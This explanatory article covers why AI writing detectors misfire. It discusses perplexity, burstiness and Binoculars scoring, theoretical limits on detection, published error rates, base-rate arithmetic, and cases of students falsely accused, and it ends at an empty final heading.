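# Ars Technica's explanation of why AI writing detectors do not work

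## Why would a detector say that AI wrote the US Constitution?

An AI writing detector is software that estimates whether a text was written by a person or by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Demand for detectors grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and students found that it could draft their essays. In January 2023 Edward Tian, a Princeton University undergraduate, put a detector called GPTZero online. Teachers could also use ZeroGPT or OpenAI's own classifier. By July 2023 the lawyer Nelson (2023) was complaining, in *AI Detector Believes the U.S. Constitution Was Written by AI*, that professors were failing students who had not used AI.

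*Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023), an article by Benj Edwards, prompted Nelson's post. The technology site Ars Technica had published the article on 14 July. It later carried the title *Why AI writing detectors don't work*, and Gonzaga University lists it under that title in a research guide.

A detector reported that AI had almost certainly written a section of the US Constitution, which dates from 1787. Selections from the Bible got the same result. In the article, as Nelson relays it, Edwards explained that detectors look at how predictable and how uniform a text is. People often write predictably, especially in law and in some academic work, and developers can train a model to vary its sentences as people do, so neither property proves whether a person or AI wrote a text. Edwards also cited a University of Maryland study in which paraphrasing was enough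 to get AI text past detectors, and quoted the AI researcher Simon Willison, who thought the products were "mostly snake oil".

### Probabilities and errors

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the opening of a text, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Almost all of the probability falls on "Paris" after "the capital of France is", while several words share it after "my favourite colour is". To write, the program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Illinois State University's *Why Don't AI Detectors Work?*, a guide for teaching staff that draws on Edwards, compares this to the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. The program can also calculate the probability it would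 have given to each token in a finished text. The kind of detector that Edwards described uses these probabilities.

Detectors make two kinds of error, which are usually measured separately. One is the false positive, in which a detector flags a human-written text as AI-written, as happened with the Constitution. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts flagged this way. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector fails to flag. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of AI-written texts that it does flag, so it and the false negative rate always sum to 100%. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It would flag about 95 of 100 AI essays and wrongly flag about 5 of 100 human essays. Both rates describe texts whose origin is already known.

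### Perplexity and burstiness

Perplexity, the main quantity in Edwards's account, measures how surprising a text is to a given language model, meaning how low a probability the model assigns it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Ars Technica that it reflects "how surprising is this language based on what I've seen?" Edwards gives the example of "I'd like a cup of", which most people would finish with "water", "coffee" or "tea". A model trained on a lot of English also gives those words high probability, so "I'd like a cup of coffee" has low perplexity. "I'd like a cup of spiders" has high perplexity, so in theory a machine would be unlikely to write it.

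The exact definition takes the logarithm of each token's probability, averages these over the text, reverses the sign and raises *e* to the result:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L] )

where L is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in the text. Suppose that a four-token text has the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. Their negative logarithms are about 0.69, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.51, which average 0.38, and exp(0.38) gives a perplexity of about 1.47. Now put "spiders" at the end and let the last probability be 0.00001. Its negative logarithm is about 11.5, the average jumps to 3.13, and the perplexity is about 23. One can read the figure as a number of options: at 1.47 the model is on average close to certain of each token, while at 23 it does about as well as someone guessing among 23 equally likely tokens.

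A single strange word matters this much only in a very short text. If the "spiders" phrase appeared among 96 more tokens as predictable as those in the first version, the perplexity of the whole text would be about 1.64. An essay's score therefore depends on hundreds of ordinary word choices, and a writer who usually picks the expected word will score low even if an occasional phrase is original.

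No particular perplexity separates human writing from machine writing, either. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian says there is no absolute scale, but offers a rule of thumb that a text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to be by a person. By that standard, even the made-up 23 is low. *Perplexing Perplexity*, a post, describes its writer's attempt at a flat paragraph about Immanuel Kant, using common word combinations and simple grammar. GPTZero gave the paragraph a perplexity of 22.3 and concluded that AI had probably written all of it.

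GPTZero combined perplexity with burstiness, which Edwards described as variation in the length and structure of sentences. A person may follow a long, winding sentence with a short one, whereas a model's sentences tend to be more regular. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* defines burstiness slightly differently, as how much perplexity varies over a document. The two definitions can give different results, since a writer can vary sentence length a great deal while keeping every sentence predictable. Both assume that a model's text is more uniform because the model applies the same rule to each choice of token, while people vary between predictable and unusual choices.

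Many people do not vary their writing much. Illinois State University points out that memos and policy documents call for stable sentence structure, and academic writing reuses set phrases so that readers can follow it. Students who are new to a genre borrow even more heavily from their teachers' wording and from model answers. A careful, formal and slightly monotonous writer therefore scores low on both perplexity and burstiness, so measuring burstiness does not correct a misleading perplexity score. GPTZero used both measures alongside other features of a document until autumn 2023, a few months after the article, when it moved to a deep-learning system.

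### Predictable because it is conventional

A text can have low perplexity for two reasons, and both apply to the Constitution. The prose may be plain or conventional, so that the next word is the one most writers would have chosen, or the model may have seen that very text many times during training. Only the first reason can apply to a new essay, so a detector's mistake on the Constitution suggests a risk to new essays only if conventional prose helped cause it.

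*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence that conventional wording alone is enough to get human writing flagged as AI. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61.22% of them. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the others. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, perplexity rose and the average false positive rate fell to 11.77%. They also had ChatGPT simplify essays by American eighth-graders, and the share flagged rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

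ChatGPT had edited both the American and the TOEFL essays, so the new flags on the American essays could be called partly correct. But the TOEFL essays became less likely to be flagged after this editing. In both sets, the scores changed with the vocabulary. The samples were small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already old in 2023.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) makes a much larger comparison, using 13 detectors to score 135,389 pairs of documents from a professional academic editing service. Each pair is one text before and after editing, so the author and content stay the same and any change in score has to come from style. Scores changed more when the editing was heavier, but some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one. The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13 detectors.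 Style therefore affects many detectors, but only some designs tend to score plain prose as more machine-like.

Detectors can also flag prose that is complex but conventional. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites work in which the literature-review sections of academic papers were especially prone to false positives, presumably because of their formulaic style. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, measured the effect of formality. When one formal and one informal text, both written by people, are picked at random, perplexity under a reference model ranks the formal one as more machine-like 67.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Smirnov also found that detectors cleared non-native essays fairly easily but had more trouble clearing polished native prose, roughly the reverse of what the 2023 tests found. The groups most often wrongly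 flagged vary with the detector and the comparison, but predictable writing is the common element.

Perplexity still has some value as a signal. In Smirnov's samples, between 74% and 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 had lower perplexity than the median text of matched length by a professional writer. But as Schnell notes, the statistical signal may be real "without its cause being unique". One would expect low perplexity from a machine, but also from a lawyer, a nervous student or someone writing in a second language.

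### Predictable because the model has memorised it

Tian told Ars Technica that the Constitution appears repeatedly in the training data of large language models, so the models learn to generate similar text, and "GPTZero predicts text likely to be generated by large language models". He did not mention plain style. Training adjusts a model to lower the average negative log probability of the training text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. If a document appears often enough, the model becomes able to continue it nearly word for word, and researchers call such text memorised. The model can then predict each next word of "We the People of the United States" with near certainty, even though nobody writes like that today.

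Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* with their own detector, Binoculars, which addresses a weakness of plain perplexity. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will contain unlikely words and so have high perplexity, although a machine wrote it. Binoculars corrects for this by measuring how surprising a text is compared with what a machine would have written at the same points.

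Binoculars uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version tuned to follow instructions, Falcon-7B-Instruct. It computes the log-perplexity of the text under the instruction-tuned model. At each position, it also computes how surprising tokens drawn from Falcon-7B's next-token probabilities would be, on average, under the instruction-tuned model. Averaging this over the whole text gives the logarithm of the cross-perplexity. The score is the log-perplexity divided by the log cross-perplexity. Human text averages around 1, because people's words are about as surprising as the tokens drawn from Falcon-7B, or more so. Binoculars classifies text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written.

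Hans and colleagues scored 11 famous or potentially memorised texts. The Constitution scored lowest, at 0.76, which made it the most machine-like. Three of the 11 fell on the machine side of the threshold. The table shows those three and three others for comparison, with ordinary perplexity calculated from the published logarithms.

| Text | Perplexity | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict |
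|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 1.95 | 0.668 | 0.879 | 0.760 | machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 2.7 | 1.000 | 1.234 | 0.810 | machine |
| Snippet from the *Cosmos* series | 10.9 | 2.391 | 2.828 | 0.845 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 3.1 | 1.117 | 1.219 | 0.917 | human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 15.2 | 2.719 | 2.750 | 0.989 | human |
| "To Fall in Love With You" | 27.0 | 3.297 | 3.266 | 1.010 | human |

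A perplexity of 1.95 is extraordinarily low for real prose, not far above that of the toy sentence about coffee. The two songs, both by Bob Dylan, come closest to isolating the effect of fame. "Blowin' in the Wind" is famous, while "To Fall in Love With You" is unreleased, and the famous song's perplexity is about a ninth of the other's. A detector using perplexity alone could easily have flagged "Blowin' in the Wind". Dividing by cross-perplexity prevented this because both models also made confident predictions about what should come next, but the song clears the threshold by less than 0.02.

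*A Tale of Two Cities* has one of the best-known openings in English, yet the chapter as a whole scored like ordinary human writing, so fame matters only when a model can recite the text. The *Cosmos* snippet failed with a perplexity of about 11, which is far too high for word-for-word recall, so its style presumably contributed. The 11 texts include no obscure eighteenth-century legal document, so the test can't separate the effects of memorisation and stiff legal English on the Constitution's score. Memorisation is very likely the larger part, because the Constitution's perplexity is below 2.

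Hans and colleagues do not regard the result as a malfunction because, they argue, memorised text is both human writing and "text that is likely to be generated by an LLM", a large language model. Flagging it may be welcome when the aim is to catch plagiarism, since a student who hands in the Constitution has not written it, but it would be a nuisance to anyone trying to remove AI output from a collection of human texts. Tian defended GPTZero in the same way. Both fairly describe what their scores measure, but in doing so they concede Edwards's main point. A teacher wants to know who wrote the essay, while the score measures only how plausibly a model could have produced it.

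Theory suggests that refining this kind of detector would not remove the overlap. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, compare machine-text detection with membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. They prove that, under idealised assumptions about training, the best possible test for both is the same ratio, the text's probability under the model divided by its probability in human writing at large. Memorisation raises the text's probability under the model, just as machine authorship does. In their experiments with 15 methods, some built for each task, Binoculars had the best average performance on both. The proof does not cover classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI text.

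### What the error predicts about a new essay

We can infer very little from the Constitution about how often a detector will flag new work, because it is an extreme case even among texts that a model has seen. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model GPT-Neo with similar passages that were not in it. The simplest test, based on the model's probabilities, ranked the training passage as the more familiar of a pair only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Being in the training data usually has a small effect on a text's perplexity. Only heavy repetition there produces a perplexity as low as the Constitution's, and a student's new essay has not appeared there at all. A civics paper that quotes the Constitution at length would be an exception, because the quoted passages would lower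 the perplexity of the whole paper.

Binoculars gets the Constitution badly wrong but is nearly always right about essays by learners of English, at least on one collection. Hans and colleagues tested it on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners post their academic writing for correction. It correctly classified 99.67% of them as human, both before and after grammar correction, a false positive rate of about 0.3%. Smirnov's comparison of formal and informal writing is consistent with this, since Binoculars ranked the formal text as more machine-like only 45.4% of the time, slightly less than chance.

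Conventional prose is the cause that also applies in the classroom. The TOEFL essays were not famous texts, but seven detectors still flagged most of them on average. Edwards's one undisputed example is enough to prove that human writing can have very low perplexity, but it doesn't give a false positive rate for students. Measuring that rate requires new essays of known origin, by writers like the ones whose work the detector will judge.

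## How accurate were detectors in 2023, and how accurate are they now?

On 20 July 2023, six days after the Ars Technica article, OpenAI withdrew the detector it had released on 31 January because of its "low rate of accuracy". The release announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reports that on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts as "likely AI-written" and wrongly labelled 9% of the human-written ones as AI-written. OpenAI also warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters.

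The 26% is a true positive rate, not the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that a detector classifies correctly, so it depends on the mix. On an equal mix, this classifier would have been right 58.5% of the time, the average of 26% for AI texts and 91% for human texts. If only one text in ten came from AI, its accuracy would have been 84.5%, although the tool would be no better. A program that called every text human would score 90% on that same mix without catching any AI text. The two error rates are therefore more informative than a single accuracy figure.

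OpenAI then told teachers that no detector was reliable, answering "Do AI detectors work?" with "In short, no" in guidance that Ars Technica reported that September. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Schneier, 2023) reproduces more of the guidance, in which OpenAI said that a detector it had tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, a mistake much like the one with the Constitution. OpenAI added that ChatGPT cannot tell whether a text is AI-written, and that its answers to questions such as "did you write this?" have no basis in fact. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had gone further in July, telling Ars that "AI writing is undetectable and likely to remain so", a remark that Belshaw, in *AI writing detectors don't work*, quotes from the September report.

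### A limit on every detector

Mollick was also making a prediction, and some theory supported it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), almost certainly the Maryland study that Edwards cited, derived a limit on how well any detector can perform.

Most detectors give a text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text, so researchers often use a measure that covers all thresholds at once, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that always scores AI text higher gets 1.

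The limit depends on how much human and machine writing differ, as measured by total variation distance (TV). For any set of texts, a human source and a machine source each have some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest gap between those two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

The texts that a detector would flag are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Applying this at every threshold gives the bound:

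AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of AI texts when TV is 0.5, and at most 11% when TV is 0.1. Catching 90% at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The bound is sound, but the prediction also requires better language models to lower TV, and the evidence for this was thin. Nobody can measure TV directly for real prose, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues instead used small networks trained on artificial data, and GPT-2 models of increasing size with the vocabulary reduced to five groups of tokens. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they were imitating. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, and the tuning that makes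 a chatbot helpful can also give its prose a recognisable style.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector has more than one sample. If every post on a social media account comes from the same source, each post adds evidence. As the number of posts grows, the TV between collections of human and AI posts approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², so if the TV between single posts is half as large, the detector needs about four times as many. Detection is impossible only if human and AI text have exactly the same distribution.

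This helps less with a student's essay, which is a single text whose sentences are not independent samples. Schnell points out that a longer text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that its error need not approach zero without further assumptions about how human and AI writing differ. Schnell considers the two results compatible because one is about human and AI writing becoming more alike, and the other is about what more evidence can do while some difference remains. Only tests can establish how large that difference is for current models.

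### Learning from examples

Pangram, a leading commercial detector, is a neural network trained on labelled human and AI texts to tell them apart, and does not use perplexity. According to the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), its developers match human texts in the training set with AI texts of very similar content, so that the network can't tell them apart by topic. They then run the first version on a large pool of other human texts, add the ones it wrongly flags to the training set, along with an AI counterpart for each, and train the network again. Since most texts are easy to classify, this focuses the training on the human writing that looks most like AI's.

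A plain perplexity rule has no equivalent step. Predictable prose gets a low perplexity however many examples the developers examine, so they can only move the threshold. A classifier can learn that some kinds of predictable prose are usually written by humans. But training doesn't guarantee a good detector. OpenAI's failed tool was also a trained classifier, a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic.

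*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detector companies Pangram and GPTZero claim accuracies of 99.98% on AI-generated text and 99.39% on a test covering several domains, respectively.

### Tests by outsiders

Outside tests come close to these claims for some kinds of text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. They had each of four AI models write a matching set. With the threshold at 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI, Originality.ai flagged 0.11% and GPTZero 0.71%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model, and GPTZero missed between 0.3% and 2.9%. Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4. An open-source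 classifier trained on GPT-2's output flagged 95% of the human passages, so one detector's result is a poor guide to another's.

Jabarian and Imas also report results at thresholds they chose using the same passages they tested. These results overstate the detectors' accuracy, because a user cannot know the best threshold in advance. Pangram's best threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

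Short texts caused more errors. Pangram flagged 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews under 50 words as AI, and GPTZero flagged 3.3%. The gap between the two products was much larger on AI text that had been run through software designed to hide its origin. GPTZero missed around half or more of these passages in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022, by 99 well-known writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, half from plain prompts and half in imitation of one of the writers.

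| Passages | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 495 human | flagged as AI | 0 | 0 | 19 (3.8%) |
| 297 AI, plain prompt | missed | 0 | 2 (0.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 297 AI, imitating a writer | missed | 30 (10.1%) | 32 (10.8%) | 53 (17.8%) |

Fiction accounted for 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives. Among the imitations, scientific prose was the hardest to detect, and each detector missed between 24% and 29% of it. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "mixed" verdict, which Epoch counted as a miss when the text was AI-written. Counting those verdicts as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations to 6.1% and GPTZero's to 8.8%.

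Epoch describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, but GPTZero had already dropped that method, so its good result is not evidence that perplexity-based rules now work.

A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, so these figures, with nearly all plainly prompted text caught and almost no human text flagged, are possible only if TV is close to 1. Three years of better models have not made human and AI text hard to tell apart in 500-word passages like these, although imitation does bring them closer, as Sadasivan and colleagues expected.

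### What zero errors can establish

A detector that makes no errors on 495 human passages may still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate were 0.6%, the chance of getting all 495 right would be 0.994⁴⁹⁵, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the result is consistent with a rate as high as about six false positives per thousand human texts. The uncertainty is somewhat greater because Epoch took five passages from each writer, so the passages are not fully independent.

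Larger samples allow a tighter limit on the false positive rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers published between 2009 and 2018, and Pangram flagged one. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version, Pangram 4.1, on 9,687 English texts written by people. It flagged none of them, which by the same calculation puts the limit at about 0.03% for human texts of this kind. It also caught 97% of the study's fully AI-generated texts. However, one of the study's twelve authors works for Pangram, and most of the texts came from public datasets that may have been in the detector's training data.

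*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, which are closer to classroom writing than the work of established authors is. Both detectors had low false positive rates when only a verdict of "AI" counted as positive. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted, and Pangram's was much higher when "mixed" verdicts were included. A teacher who treats any hint of AI as a positive result therefore cannot rely on the published rates.

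Desai and colleagues also found that general-purpose AI models can now detect AI writing. They gave each model one text at a time and asked who had written it, with no web access or examples to compare. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy in identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

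OpenAI's advice that a chatbot's opinion is worthless as evidence is therefore out of date for the best models. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story the magazine had published. Desai and colleagues think Granta asked only a few months too early. The models still have no record of what they have written for other people, but they have become good at recognising AI writing.

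### New models, unfamiliar texts and other languages

A trained classifier learns from the AI writing that existed when its developers built it, and a new model may write differently. To measure this, Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 of the abstracts. They trained their own detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version being tested caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 versions. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

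The commercial product had similar gaps. Pangram 3.3.2, the version Epoch tested, missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. These rewrites were harder to catch than text from a plain prompt because the models were reworking abstracts that people had written. In another test, the same detector caught every plainly prompted passage. Binoculars, which Nakajima and Mizuno used as released, missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every model version.

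A classifier may also learn accidental features of its training texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on 30 measurable features, such as punctuation and variation in sentence length. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Classifiers trained on a collection called PAN CLEF scored 95 to 97 out of 100 on other texts from that collection, but only 67 to 77 on another called COLING. The best PAN CLEF classifier missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 and 0.4% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, while the best COLING classifier missed 3% and 18%.

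The COLING classifier relied heavily on the number of paragraphs. The AI texts it caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged both had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it cleared had a median of 17. It had apparently learned to treat a formatting choice, putting the text in a single block, as a sign of AI. According to the published counts, it flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%, and still had an F1 of about 80. These numbers do not apply to commercial detectors, which are far more sophisticated, but they show that a classifier can have a respectable overall score despite a very high false positive rate.

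The gap can be even wider between languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested five free, English-trained detectors on Kazakh texts from before ChatGPT. At its default setting, the worst flagged 81.4% of the human passages. Its AUROC was 0.292, so it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than AI text. Another flagged 79.6% of student reports and essays. A third flagged no text at all, human or AI. When Ozaman reset the thresholds to flag 1% of human passages in a separate Kazakh sample, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages.

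When Ozaman checked a random sample of 52 human-written passages from the Kazakh data, only 33 were sound. The others included broken text and passages that read like translations. The worst detector also flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages, so bad data cannot explain the false positives.

Training on Kazakh made detectors much better at ranking AI texts above human ones. One of Ozaman's own classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.998, but at its default threshold it still flagged 24.4% of human excerpts cut to 50 words, partly because the AI texts in its training set were shorter than the human ones. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai did not list Kazakh as a supported language in October 2026, so their low false positive rates in English are no reason for a Kazakh university to trust them.

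## Can a detector's result justify accusing a student?

Turnitin, whose detector many universities run on submitted work, warns its customers against using a score as the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student", according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. Some universities have nevertheless accused students with little other evidence.

### Three accusations

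In early 2023 a history professor at the University of California, Davis, noticed that a student's answers on a take-home exam "(bore) little resemblance to the questions", according to a USA Today report quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *AI at Davis* (2023). She ran the answers through detection software including GPTZero, which indicated that AI had written them. She failed the student and referred the case to the university's disciplinary office.

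The student had worked in Google Docs, and its time-stamped edit history showed how he had composed the answer over two or three hours, according to Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*. His family also found that the detector flagged Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and parts of the Book of Genesis. The university cleared him.

The edit history was much better evidence because it concerned the disputed text itself. A detector may flag a famous speech because a model has memorised it, which cannot happen with a new exam answer. Still, the history could not rule out that someone had typed out a chatbot's answer by hand. Mollenkamp (2023), in *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple*, reports a similar caution from academic-integrity specialists, who point out that dropping a charge means only that nobody proved misconduct.

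The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reports that Turnitin labelled more than 90% of a Johns Hopkins University student's communications paper as AI-generated that spring. The instructor, Taylor Hahn, asked for notes on a video call, and the student produced drafts and highlighted PDFs. Hahn concluded that Turnitin was wrong. Turnitin also flagged most of another paper, although Hahn had worked on its outline and drafts with the student who wrote it.

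A case at Adelphi University in New York reached a court. In November 2024 an autistic first-year student submitted a history essay, written with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. The professor gave the essay a zero and reported the student, who denied that AI had written it. Newsday reported that the university also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. The student's parents tried two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, and both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. The university's academic integrity officer found a violation and ordered the student to attend a plagiarism workshop.

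The professor then emailed the student that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and suggested replying that the essay "was not written with AI". The same officer who had issued the finding rejected the appeal. On 28 January 2026, the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it from the student's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation, the student had not had an adviser of his choice, and the officer had ignored the other detectors' results.

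The judge ruled on the university's reasoning and procedure and did not decide whether Turnitin's score was accurate. The two scores of 0% could not establish who wrote the essay either, because detectors also miss AI text. The same essay received scores of 100% and 0%, so at least one of the tools was badly wrong.

### How many flagged students are innocent?

A disciplinary panel cannot use the false positive rate alone to work out what share of flagged essays are human-written, because that share also depends on the base rate, the proportion of AI-written essays among all those checked.

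Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 200 of which were written by AI. At the rates OpenAI published for its 2023 classifier, the detector would flag 52 of the AI essays (26% of 200) and 72 of the human ones (9% of 800). Of the 124 students flagged, 72 (58%) would be innocent. A fairly cautious reading of Epoch AI's 2026 results for the best products gives a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. At those rates, a detector would flag 180 AI essays and 4 human ones, so about 2% of the students flagged would be innocent.

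| Detector | AI essays in 1,000 | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 rates | 200 | 52 | 72 | 58% |
| OpenAI's 2023 rates | 20 | 5.2 | 88.2 | 94% |
| 90% and 0.5% | 200 | 180 | 4 | 2% |
| 90% and 0.5% | 20 | 18 | 4.9 | 21% |

If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, even the better detector is wrong about roughly one in five flagged students. Its accuracy is the same, but there are fewer guilty students to find and slightly more innocent ones to flag by mistake. Teachers rarely know what share of essays AI wrote, and that share can differ a great deal between take-home essays and in-class writing.

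Small error rates also add up over a degree. If a student writes 40 essays and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a student keeps much the same style from one essay to the next. Most students would then face a risk lower than 18%, and a few would face a much higher one.

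An instructor can use odds to combine a flag with other evidence. A flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote an essay by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is about 2.9 for OpenAI's classifier and 180 for the better detector. If 200 of 1,000 essays are by AI, the odds start at 1 to 4, and a flag from the better detector raises them to 45 to 1. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but it has less effect if it depends on the same features of the text as the flag.

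At Davis, the professor's suspicion and the detector's score may well have been based on the same feature of the writing. By the student's account, the professor had found the answer too general, and perplexity-based detectors tend to flag general, conventional prose. Checking with a second detector has a similar weakness, because it can repeat the first one's mistakes. In the 2023 tests by Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of essays on average. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged the same essay in at most about 3 of 91 cases, but they did so in 18.

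### Students writing in a second language

Liang and colleagues took those 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum. Eighty-nine of them were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors, whereas the detectors' average false positive rate on 88 essays by American eighth-graders was 5.19%. Liang and colleagues advised against using detectors in education, particularly on work by non-native speakers.

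The two groups differed in age and writing task as well as first language, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from language alone. The experiments in which ChatGPT changed the essays' vocabulary make a language effect likely, but it may not explain the whole gap.

False positive rates on non-native writing also depend heavily on the detector. Of the 13 detectors in *Style as a Confound*, four simple ones based on token probabilities flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT, while Binoculars flagged almost none. The four flagged just as many after native speakers edited the manuscripts, so they were evidently flagging academic prose in general.

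*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* provides the best evidence on a current commercial product. Its researchers ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each application had five essays of 250 to 500 words. When the researchers counted only high-confidence "AI written" verdicts, GPTZero had flagged almost nothing from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had submitted English test scores.

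This suggests that the bias Liang and colleagues found is not inevitable, but it doesn't rule out bias in other detectors or against other groups of students. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write more fluent English than many people preparing for TOEFL. GPTZero has also changed its method since 2023.

Hahn noticed in 2023 that Turnitin flagged international students more often. Either bias in the detector or greater use of AI by those students could produce that pattern. Essays written before ChatGPT can separate the two explanations, because any flag on them is an error. By the 2025 cycle, GPTZero was flagging at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Its low error rate on the older essays implies that most of this gap reflects greater use of AI by international applicants.

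According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin did its own research on non-native writers and reported a significant difference in false positives only for texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words. The earlier evidence that detectors mistake autistic writing for AI is anecdotal, according to the same paper. The Adelphi case is another anecdote and can't show how often detectors make this mistake.

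### What a correct flag proves

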